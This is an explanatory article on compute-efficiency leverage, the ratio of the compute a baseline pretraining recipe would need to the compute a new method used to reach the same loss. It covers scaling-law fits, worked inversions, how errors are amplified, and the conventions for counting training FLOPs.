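# Compute-Efficiency Leverage: Comparing Pretraining Methods with Power-Law Fits of Loss against Training FLOPs

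## Loss, training compute and scaling laws

Compute-efficiency leverage compares two ways of pretraining a language model. It is the compute an established recipe (the baseline) would need to reach a certain quality, divided by the compute a new recipe (the method) used to reach it. A leverage of 1.25 means the baseline would need 25% more compute. Developers rely on such ratios when they choose what goes into a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of the company's first open-weight model, describes this comparison as compulsory for every change to the pretraining recipe. The ratio makes sense only because language models improve smoothly and fairly predictably with compute.

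### Pretraining and its loss

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next token. Tokens are the words or fragments of words into which software first splits the text. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and at each position in the text it outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Training changes the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that does follow. The optimiser is the rule that sets the size and direction of each step. AdamW, the usual choice for years, scales the change for each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon work on whole matrices of parameters at once.

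The standard measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a model's loss is the average over many tokens. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of one in ten, while a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Leverage depends on the final validation loss, which is the loss at the end of a completed run on text that the developers kept out of training. Nats per token depend on how much text a token holds, so comparing models with different tokenisers requires a common unit. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures loss per byte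 of text.

### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The training compute C of a run is the total number of these steps, and the usual first estimate of it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

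C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this approximation with an operation-by-operation count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 1 percent lower and 10 percent higher. The error can be much larger if N leaves out part of the network.

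For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the 6ND estimate should count only the parameters active for each token. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Beam has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 per token, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for any one token. Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs using active parameters. Using all stored parameters would make the estimate about 21 times as large, because it would include computation that was never performed.

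### Power laws, with and without a floor

A power law in compute has the form L = A·C^(−b), where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Multiplying compute by a given factor therefore multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − b log C, so the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The coefficient A sets the line's height and the exponent b sets its steepness. Exponents for language models are small. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent.

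A straight line of this kind runs on towards zero, and the loss cannot. Text is not fully predictable, even to a perfect model, because several different words could reasonably follow most sentences. The remedy is a third number, the irreducible loss E:

L = E + A·C^(−b).

Only the part of the loss above E now shrinks by a fixed factor. On logarithmic axes, L curves and levels off, while L − E is a straight line. Because E is estimated together with A and b rather than observed directly, it often causes problems in extrapolation.

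### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the standard network design for text, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. Their compute law had no floor and an exponent of about 0.05, though they noted that the trend must flatten eventually. They concluded that most of a growing compute budget C should go to a larger model rather than more text, with the best model size N growing as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model would then be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as many tokens.

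Hoffmann and colleagues put the same question to over 400 models, of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and got a different answer. One of their three approaches was to fit the final losses with a formula in two variables:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constant A here is different from the A in the compute law. E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. In all three approaches, the best model size and the best number of tokens each grew roughly as the square root of compute. In practice this became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The paper tested this scaling by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and far less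 text. Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every evaluation, including MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions, where it scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

### From two variables to one curve

Leverage needs a loss curve in compute alone, and the Chinchilla formula supplies one. At a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only free choice. A very small N makes the size penalty large, a very large N makes the data penalty large, and somewhere between them lies a minimum. Setting the derivative to zero puts it where

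α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

This condition implies that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the lowest reachable loss follows a power law with floor E, L = E + constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This curve is the compute-optimal frontier.

Numbers make it more concrete. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, with the result E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These constants imply the following frontier:

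| Budget C (FLOPs) | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter | L − E (nats) | L (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 80 million | 2.1 billion | 26 | 1.67 | 3.49 |
| 10^20 | 850 million | 20 billion | 23 | 0.74 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 20 | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 0.14 | 1.96 |

The exponent of this frontier is 0.178, more than three times Kaplan's, but the two are not directly comparable because this one describes L − E and Kaplan's describes L. Around 10^20 FLOPs, the curve for L in the table has a local slope of −0.051 on logarithmic axes, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues reported. The curve flattens with more compute, so a straight line extended from that point would predict a loss of 1.59 nats at 10^24 FLOPs, below the fitted floor E.

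The minimisation over N and D also assumes that each run is well tuned. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, writes the frontier as two nested searches. The inner search finds the best batch size and learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) for each pair of N and D, and the outer search finds the best pair.

### What later work revised

Much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla came from how parameters and compute were counted and how training was tuned. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) applied the Chinchilla formula to models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), and recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for the best N. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues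 (2024) reached a compatible conclusion by experiment, with over 900 training runs. On one dataset, a setup like Kaplan's gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71, shortening the warmup (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser settings for each model size lowered it to 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning rate's decay schedule, but correcting it made little difference.

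Besiroglu and colleagues found a fault in the Chinchilla fit too. The published constants of the two-variable formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two approaches and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the corrected constants give about 20. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) object that the formula's sum of two separate penalties works well for balanced runs but is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the penalties to another fitted power, which cut the error in the farthest extrapolations on their own runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent.

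The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as specific to one setup. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained about 1,300 models with different tokenisers and found that the optimal ratio is stable when measured in bytes of text per parameter, at around 60. With a common tokeniser that encodes 4.57 bytes of English per token, this is 13 tokens per parameter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) adopts the rule for its reference runs but warns that the optimum may differ for its own models and data. Developers also deliberately train smaller models for longer than is optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Beam, for example, was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

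The general form of the compute law has held up better than any of these constants. Pearce and Song put the exponent of the Chinchilla frontier at 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the fit. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the exponent is one-sixth, and finds good agreement with the Chinchilla data.

A usable curve does not require the exact optimum either. If D is a fixed multiple of N, both grow as the square root of C, and the two penalties shrink as C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2). Since α and β are nearly equal, the sum is again very close to a single power law. Developers can therefore use a scaling ladder, a series of runs of one recipe at increasing sizes, often with a constant number of tokens per parameter. Reflection AI's ladder ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before the final model of 23 billion, though the company found little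 signal below half a billion. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for architecture research, uses five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and fits a separate law to each architecture.

### Why a single comparison can mislead

Training a method and a baseline once each, at the same size and on the same tokens, takes less compute than a ladder, but comparing their losses can be biased because equal tokens need not mean equal compute. A looped transformer passes each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters, so this comparison favors it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work had shown looped models ahead of ordinary ones at matched parameters and data, but had not established any advantage when each design used its best size and amount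 of data for the same compute. The comparison is biased against a mixture-of-experts model when it is matched to an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, because it does a small fraction of the ordinary model's arithmetic per token and the comparison doesn't account for this.

Comparing at equal training steps is looser still, since a step can contain any number of tokens. People may also be tempted to compare two loss curves partway through a run, when their order can still change. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model trained with AdamW finished clearly ahead of one trained with its predecessor Adam, but overtook it only about 80 percent of the way through the learning-rate schedule, so a comparison at the halfway mark would have favoured the wrong optimiser. Wen, Hall and colleagues saw such curves cross more than once in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where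 to Find Them* (2025).

A method's advantage can shrink or grow with scale, and a test at one size can't show which. Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best, all matrix-based, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast with 1.2 billion. They measured speed in tokens because a good implementation keeps these optimisers' overhead under 10 percent per step. That simplification is reasonable for a gain of 1.4, but an overhead near the limit would cancel almost all of a gain of 1.1. The decline may not happen in every case. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, with its settings properly scaled, keeps a 40 percent advantage across sizes. In their own experiments, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as a model that gains layers during training at 10^20 FLOPs, and 1.8 times as much at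 1.2 × 10^21.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the difference in pretraining loss between Muon and AdamW narrows as models grow. The saving in compute may not narrow as well, because the loss curve flattens and each further reduction of 0.01 nats requires a larger percentage increase in compute. On the frontier in the table above, that reduction takes 8 percent more compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 50 percent more at 10^24.

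## The ratio and its algebra

Leverage turns a difference in loss into a ratio of compute. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which introduces a set of learning-rate rules called HyperP, defines it as

ρ = C_base / C*.

C* is the compute the method used, and L* is the final validation loss it reached. C_base is the compute at which the baseline's fitted power law reaches the same loss. This value is an estimate, and usually nobody has trained a baseline at exactly that budget.

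Finding C_base means running the baseline's curve backwards. If the curve is L = E + A·C^(−b), setting L to L* and subtracting the floor gives L* − E = A·C_base^(−b), and solving for the compute gives

C_base = (A / (L* − E))^(1/b).

All three constants come from the baseline's ladder, so one completed run of the method is enough to compute its leverage. The formula works only if L* is above the floor E. If the floor is 1.8 nats, no amount of compute brings the baseline to 1.7, and a loss of 1.81 would give an implausibly large ratio. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) leaves the floor out of its baseline curve so that every positive loss corresponds to a finite amount of training.

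### A worked example

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) fits the baseline curve L = 0.641 + 26.4·C^(−0.0574) to five transformers. At 10^20 FLOPs, C^(−0.0574) is 0.0711, so the baseline is 26.4 × 0.0711 = 1.878 nats above the floor of 0.641, at a loss of 2.519.

Suppose a new method reaches 2.50 with the same 10^20 FLOPs. It is 1.859 nats above the baseline's floor, and the inversion gives

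C_base = (26.4 / 1.859)^(1/0.0574) = 14.201^17.422 ≈ 1.19 × 10^20.

The leverage is 1.19. The method lowered the loss by only 0.7 percent, but the baseline would need about 19 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

Repeating such a calculation from published coefficients requires more digits than papers usually print. If the true A were 26.44 instead of 26.40, C_base would be 2.7 percent higher, and if the true b were 0.05744, it would be 3.2 percent lower. Both values round to the published ones, and both shifts are about as large as the 3.4 percent advantage that Karypis and colleagues report for their method at their largest scale.

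### The exchange rate between loss and compute

For small differences there is a shortcut. The slope of the baseline's curve against the logarithm of compute is

dL / d ln C = −b·A·C^(−b) = −b(L − E).

Let ΔL be the baseline's fitted loss at C* minus the method's loss L*. Dividing this gap by the slope gives the extra compute it is worth, in logarithmic units:

ln ρ ≈ ΔL / (b(L − E)).

In the example, b(L − E) is 0.0574 × 1.878 = 0.108. The gap of 0.0186 nats gives ln ρ ≈ 0.173 and again ρ ≈ 1.19. A gap of 0.001 nats is worth about 1 percent of compute. The shortcut comes from the exact expression

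ln ρ = (1/b) · ln[(L − E) / (L* − E)],

where L is the baseline's loss at C*, and it holds while ΔL is small compared with L − E. For a gap of 0.2 nats it gives a leverage of 6.4, when the exact answer is 7.1.

The exchange rate between loss and compute depends on the curve and on the position along it. On the example's curve, 0.001 nats corresponds to 0.9 percent of compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.6 percent at 10^24, because L − E shrinks as compute grows. In the HyperP experiments, a drop of 0.224 nats corresponds to about 5.2 times the compute for a dense model (one without separate experts), whereas on the example's curve at 10^20 FLOPs the same drop corresponds to a factor of 9.

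Fits with quite different parameters can still give similar rates. The refitted Chinchilla frontier has an exponent of 0.178, three times the example's, but at 10^20 FLOPs it is only 0.74 nats above its floor. The product b(L − E) is 0.13 there and 0.11 in the example. This product is the local slope of the curve, which a ladder of runs determines much better than b or E separately.

### A measured point against a fitted curve

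The ratio compares one measured run of the method, including any good or bad luck in that run, with a smooth curve through several baseline runs. As a result, a baseline run does not score exactly 1 against its own curve. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, uses the same ratio and notes this effect in a chart caption. In the worked example, a baseline run that finished 0.002 nats above the curve would have a leverage of 0.98. Compared with that run, the method's advantage would be 1.21 rather than 1.19.

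*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* deals with this by also reading the baseline's final loss off the fitted curve. Its ratio then compares two readings from one curve, so an error that shifts both by the same percentage cancels, but noise in the baseline's final run now affects the result. The ratio also counts baseline training steps and does not divide by the variant's own compute, so it equals leverage only when the variant and the baseline used the same amount of compute.

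Another option is to fit a curve to the method too. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, did this for an optimiser that runs on top of another one, such as AdamW. After every K ordinary steps, SNOO treats the total change in the parameters as a single large step and applies momentum to it. With subscript 1 for the baseline and 2 for the method, their "compute factor" at budget C is

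γ = (1/C) · (A₁ / (E₂ + A₂·C^(−b₂) − E₁))^(1/b₁).

This is the same inversion, with the method's fitted loss in place of its measured loss. Chen and colleagues also compare two fitted curves. A lucky run affects the ratio less when both losses are fitted. If the method in the example reached 2.50 but its fitted curve passed through 2.503 at that budget, the ratio would be 1.16 instead of 1.19. Two curves also allow a comparison at budgets where neither recipe has a run.

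However, the method now needs its own ladder of training runs, and errors from both fits carry into the result. Kallusky and colleagues trained open-source models of four sizes, from 125 million to 1 billion parameters, and found compute factors of 1.4 to 1.69 over AdamW. They fitted each curve's three free constants to only four sizes. They warn that such a fit can have high variance and overfit, and they treat the apparent growth of the advantage with scale as preliminary. Their larger experiments, up to 10^23 FLOPs, gave factors of 1.5 to 2.5.

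Some researchers skip the power law and join the baseline's runs with straight lines. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) does this on logarithmic axes, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) uses linear axes. The baseline's ratio is then exactly 1 at each of its own runs, but the lines don't average out the noise in those runs.

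The most direct check is to train the baseline at the larger budget and see whether it catches up. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted that a certain mixture-of-experts design would have a leverage of more than 7 over a dense model. They trained a version with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. With equal tokens, leverage reduces to the ratio of compute per token, which is about 7 here. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower training loss, in line with the prediction. However, the test used equal data rather than the best split between model size and data for each design.

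### One ratio, several names

The quantity has no settled name. Tian and colleagues call it "efficiency leverage", and the HyperP paper calls it "compute efficiency leverage". Microsoft AI calls it "efficiency gain" and sometimes uses training time in place of FLOPs, so the unit is worth checking. "Compute multiplier" is probably the most common term in recent papers. "Compute-equivalent gain" appears mostly in research on how fast AI algorithms improve, where the measure of quality may be a benchmark score instead of a loss.

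| Name | Used by | How the baseline's compute is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency leverage | *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | Fitted curve, at the method's measured loss |
| Efficiency gain | Microsoft AI | Fitted curve, at the method's measured loss |
| Efficiency leverage | Tian and colleagues | Power laws without a floor |
| Compute factor | Kallusky and colleagues | Fitted curve, at the method's fitted loss |
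| Compute multiplier | Chen and colleagues | Two fitted curves at the same loss |
| Compute multiplier | Karypis and colleagues; Ferbach and colleagues; *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* | Straight lines between the baseline's runs |

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses "compute multiplier" in a different sense, unrelated to pretraining loss. There it means the experimental compute that human experts need for a given score, divided by what the AI system needs.

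"A leverage of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOPs" can mean two things. Under the HyperP definition, the method used 10^20 FLOPs and the baseline would need 1.55 × 10^20. Chen and colleagues note that the ratio can also be indexed by the baseline's compute, in which case the baseline used 10^20 FLOPs and the method needed 6.5 × 10^19. The difference matters only if the ratio changes noticeably between the method's budget and the baseline's.

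### More compute for the baseline, less for the method

A leverage of 1.4 means that the baseline needs 40 percent more compute than the method. The method therefore uses 1/1.4 = 0.71 of the baseline's compute, a saving of 29 percent. Ferbach and colleagues describe a multiplier of 1.4 as "40% savings in compute". Their formula for efficiency, (C_base − C*)/C*, gives 0.4 because it divides by the method's compute, but a saving is normally expressed as a share of the baseline's compute.

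| Leverage ρ | Extra compute the baseline needs (ρ − 1) | Compute the method saves (1 − 1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 3% | 3% |
| 1.19 | 19% | 16% |
| 1.4 | 40% | 29% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 600% | 86% |

The percentage saved and the baseline's percentage of extra compute are almost the same for small gains and very different for large ones. A saving cannot reach 100 percent, so "150 percent savings" must refer to the baseline's extra compute. Chen and colleagues' phrase "1.55× less compute" means 35 percent less.

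Some comparisons use the inverse ratio, which divides the method's compute by the baseline's. An inverse ratio of 0.7 means the method needs 70 percent of the baseline's compute, while a ρ of 0.7 means it needs 43 percent more compute than the baseline. Kallusky and colleagues give one result in both forms. In a run with 300 million parameters, SNOO reached AdamW's final loss after 78 percent of the steps, which they also express as a speedup of 1.28. This is not quite a leverage, because SNOO was still partway through its learning-rate schedule at that point. A run planned to finish there would probably have reached a lower loss.

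### Why not simply report the loss gap?

The practical value of a gap in nats is hard to judge. At 10^23 FLOPs, SNOO lowered dense models' loss on the answers to three benchmarks by 3.3 to 4.0 percent, which sounds minor. The compute factors for these models ranged from 1.35 to 2.75 across the ladder, with the larger gains at larger scales. Developers budget training in compute, so they can weigh a compute factor directly against the cost of adopting a new optimiser.

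The same gap in loss also takes more compute to close at larger budgets, because the loss curve flattens. Kallusky and colleagues report compute factors for this reason.

Leverage also multiplies across a series of changes. At a given loss, if recipe B has a leverage of 1.1 over A, and C has a leverage of 1.1 over B, then C has a leverage of 1.21 over A, because B's compute cancels. Microsoft AI works this way, testing each change at several budgets and building accepted changes into the next baseline. Multiplying is not valid for two changes that researchers tested separately against the same baseline, since the changes may overlap or interfere.

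### Small errors become large ones

The main objection to the ratio is that it magnifies errors. The inversion raises A/(L* − E) to the power 1/b. In the example 1/b is 17.4, so an error of 1 percent in L* − E becomes an error of about 19 percent in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* estimates that final losses vary by 0.1 percent between runs with identical settings, and advises ignoring smaller differences. At a loss of 2.519, that variation is 0.0025 nats, which corresponds to a 2.4 percent difference in compute. A leverage of 1.02 from a single run is therefore weak evidence of any gain.

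Karypis and colleagues' method, which lets a model learn the frequencies it uses to encode token positions, is a good test case because its effect is small. They trained the baseline and the method three times each with 217 million parameters, varying the random starting values and the data order. The method reached a lower loss every time, by 0.0057, 0.0087 and 0.0052 nats. On their fitted curve, these gaps correspond to leverages of about 1.04, 1.07 and 1.04. It is fairly safe to conclude that the method helps at this size, but one pair of runs could not have shown whether the gain was 4 or 7 percent.

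The objection is partly unfair, since the conversion magnifies real differences and noise alike. A gap three times as large as the noise in nats is still about three times as large in compute. But the conversion also makes leverage depend on the height of the fitted curve. If the baseline's curve is 0.003 nats too high near 10^20 FLOPs, every leverage computed there is almost 3 percent too high, even if the runs were perfect. Karypis and colleagues point out that a poor fit can be off by more than the gaps of 0.003 to 0.010 nats they were trying to measure.

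Most of this problem is avoidable when both recipes have a run at the same budget. The measured loss gap between the two runs can then go directly into ln ρ ≈ ΔL/(b(L − E)), and only the slope has to come from the fit. A 10 percent error in the slope would change the 19 percent in the worked example to between 17 and 21 percent.

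## Counting training FLOPs

Both C_base and C* in the leverage ρ = C_base / C* are FLOP counts, so the leverage depends on which operations are counted. Researchers usually calculate FLOPs from the model's dimensions instead of measuring them on the hardware, and for small models the common conventions differ by more than a factor of two. The choice of convention hardly matters when two recipes train the same network, but it can create or remove a gain when the networks differ. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 15 did not describe how they counted FLOPs or parameters.

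### The Chinchilla count, term by term

A common reference for counting training FLOPs is an appendix to the Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al.). It lists the operations in a transformer's forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into predictions. Multiplying a vector of m numbers by an m × n matrix takes mn multiplications and about as many additions, so it counts as 2mn FLOPs.

The network first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the width. Each of its ℓ layers has two parts. In the attention part, three matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the token's query against the keys of the other tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The layer then sums the values with these weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and an output projection combines their results. The second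 part, the feed-forward block, expands each vector to f numbers (here 4d) and shrinks it back to d. After the last layer, another matrix produces the logits, one score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary.

The appendix gives its formulas for a whole sequence of s tokens. The table shows them per token, divided by s, with values for the smallest and largest models in the appendix's comparison. The smallest has 73 million parameters, 10 layers, 10 heads and a width of 640. The largest has 6.8 billion parameters, 40 layers, 28 heads and a width of 3,584. In the formulas, h is the number of heads. The values assume s = 2,048 and V = 32,000.

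| Term | FLOPs per token | 73M model (millions) | 6.8B model (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2Vd | 41 | 229 |
| Query, key and value projections | ℓ · 6d² | 25 | 3,083 |
| Attention scores | ℓ · 2sd | 26 | 587 |
| Softmax | ℓ · 3hs | 0.6 | 7 |
| Weighted sum of values | ℓ · 2sd | 26 | 587 |
| Output projection | ℓ · 2d² | 8 | 1,028 |
| Feed-forward block | ℓ · 4df | 66 | 8,221 |
| Logits | 2dV | 41 | 229 |
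| Forward pass | sum | 233 | 13,971 |
| Forward and backward pass | 3 × sum | 700 | 41,914 |

The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass because each matrix product in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the matrix and one for the gradient of the matrix's input. The two passes together therefore take three times as many FLOPs as the forward pass alone.

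The embedding term covers multiplying a one-hot vector of length V by the embedding matrix, though software usually just copies the matching row of the matrix instead. With its backward pass, this term makes up 18 percent of the small model's total FLOPs but less than 2 percent of the large model's.

The attention terms are also somewhat high. Each token in a language model attends only to earlier ones, so about half of the attention scores are unnecessary. Whether the hardware skips them depends on the software.

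There is also a discrepancy in the appendix. According to its text, the count that came within 10 percent of 6ND for six models includes embeddings and logits. But with sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formulas reproduce the six published ratios only if both terms are left out. Including them puts the count for the 73-million-parameter model about 60 percent above 6ND instead of the published 3 percent, and the count for the 6.8-billion-parameter model 3 percent above instead of 1 percent below. 6ND is therefore a good approximation for large models with short contexts, but the published table makes it look better than it is for small models.

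### Two models under each convention

The next table compares counting conventions for the same two models. The reference is the Chinchilla list without the embedding term, since an embedding lookup takes almost no compute.

| Convention | 73M model (millions of FLOPs per token) | Difference | 6.8B model (millions of FLOPs per token) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and logits, forward and backward | 577 | reference | 41,226 | reference |
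| Full Chinchilla list | 700 | +21% | 41,914 | +2% |
| Layers only, forward and backward | 454 | −21% | 40,538 | −2% |
| 6 × all parameters | 438 | −24% | 40,800 | −1% |
| 6 × parameters in layers and output head | 418 | −28% | 37,682 | −9% |
| 6 × parameters in layers (Kaplan and colleagues) | 295 | −49% | 36,994 | −10% |
| Layers and logits, forward only | 192 | −67% | 13,742 | −67% |

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of N because their scaling laws then agreed better across networks of different depth. Porian and colleagues suggest that this choice also led Kaplan and colleagues to leave out the output head, the matrix that produces the logits, perhaps because their networks used one matrix for both the embedding and the head. Porian and colleagues include the head, which requires a matrix multiplication, and leave out the embedding, which is only a table lookup,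 as in the fifth row.

The parameter-based rows also leave out the attention scores and the weighted sum, which involve no parameters. Counting all parameters works well for the large model because the count includes some parameters that are used in little arithmetic, which happens to offset the missing attention operations.

Tian and colleagues calculate compute without parameter counts, as C = M·D, where M is the number of FLOPs per token and D is the number of tokens. Their main text defines M as the non-embedding FLOPs of a single forward pass, while their appendix counts training as about three forward passes and includes the logits. Under the first definition, C leaves out the backward pass, as in the last row of the table. Under the second, it is close to the reference. The factor of three cancels in their efficiency leverage, but it matters when plotting their results against compute,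 because they find that leverage grows with compute, and a value given for 10^20 FLOPs might belong at 3 × 10^20.

Absolute budgets need similar caution, because estimates can differ even for a single training run. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, its developers reported 5.76 × 10^23, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 6.3 × 10^23, a spread of 25 percent. If the baseline's compute is counted in one of these ways and the method's in another, the leverage could be off by as much as 25 percent.

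The definition of N also affects rules that set the number of training tokens per parameter. At twenty tokens per parameter, the small model trains on 1.46 billion tokens if N includes all parameters, but 0.98 billion if N excludes the embeddings. With the second definition, the smallest models in a ladder train on a third less text.

### What cancels in the ratio

If a convention captures a fraction c_base of the baseline's true compute and a fraction c* of the method's, then

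reported ρ = true ρ × c_base / c*.

Leverage is a ratio of training FLOPs, so a factor common to both methods' counts cancels. For example, leaving the backward pass out of both counts does not change the leverage. Errors that differ between the methods do not cancel, so a convention that counts all of the baseline's compute but only 80 percent of the method's makes the leverage 25 percent too high.

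The fraction cancels exactly only if it is the same at every scale. Kaplan's convention counts 51 percent of the reference FLOPs for the small model above and 90 percent for the large one. If both train on 20 tokens per parameter, the counted compute grows between them roughly as the true compute to the power 1.06. This exponent does not cancel in the ratio, so a true leverage of 1.40 would appear as 1.40^1.06 = 1.43. The error is small for modest gains and larger for the high ratios typical of mixture-of-experts models.

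Changes to the optimiser or the learning rate are the easiest case because the network stays the same. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompleteP, a set of rules for adjusting training settings as a network gets wider and deeper. For models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP used 11.8 percent fewer FLOPs than an earlier set of rules at the best shape (a leverage of 1.13) and 34.4 percent fewer in a network of 179 layers (a leverage of 1.52). Each comparison is between identical networks, so the convention for counting FLOPs has little influence on the result.

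The same paper also compares networks of different shapes, where the counting convention matters a lot. Dey and colleagues trained ten models with about 50 million non-embedding parameters each, on 20 tokens per total parameter. The deepest had 63 layers and a width of 256, and the widest had 2 layers and a width of 1,408. By Kaplan's definition they are all about the same size, but their training compute ranged from 1.25 × 10^18 to 4.02 × 10^18 FLOPs. The widest network had much larger embedding and output matrices, so it had more total parameters and was trained on more tokens. Computing 6ND with total parameters is also inaccurate. It gives only 55 percent of the detailed count for the deepest model, because attention accounts for much of that model's arithmetic, and 7 percent too much for the widest. Dey and colleagues therefore used the detailed count.

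A larger vocabulary has a similar effect. Doubling it to 64,000 adds 21 percent to the small model's compute per token and 2 percent to the large model's, but doesn't change Kaplan's count. If a small-scale test of the larger vocabulary gave a leverage of 1.15 with that count, the true value would be 0.95. Kaplan's count can therefore make a loss look like a gain in a small-scale test. The error would mostly disappear at a larger scale, so the method might appear to have stopped working.

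*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* counts training FLOPs using the Chinchilla approach, which includes the embedding, the output head and attention. This choice matters little when comparing HyperP with another way of training the same dense network, but it matters more when comparing dense models with mixture-of-experts models.

### Attention and context length

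Attention takes more FLOPs per token as the context gets longer, while the other terms stay constant. In the Chinchilla list, the scores and the weighted sum together take 4sd FLOPs per token in each layer, and the matrices take 24d². The ratio is s/(6d), so the two are equal when the context is six times the width, which is 3,840 tokens for the small model above and 21,504 for the large one.

Li and colleagues warn that 6ND may fail for models with contexts of 128,000 tokens or more. For the 6.8-billion-parameter model at 131,072 tokens, 6ND gives about 15 percent of the full FLOP count, or 27 percent if the count leaves out the unnecessary half of the attention scores. If the method and the baseline use the same attention at the same context length, much of this error cancels. However, if a method reduces the compute used for attention, 6ND does not reflect the reduction.

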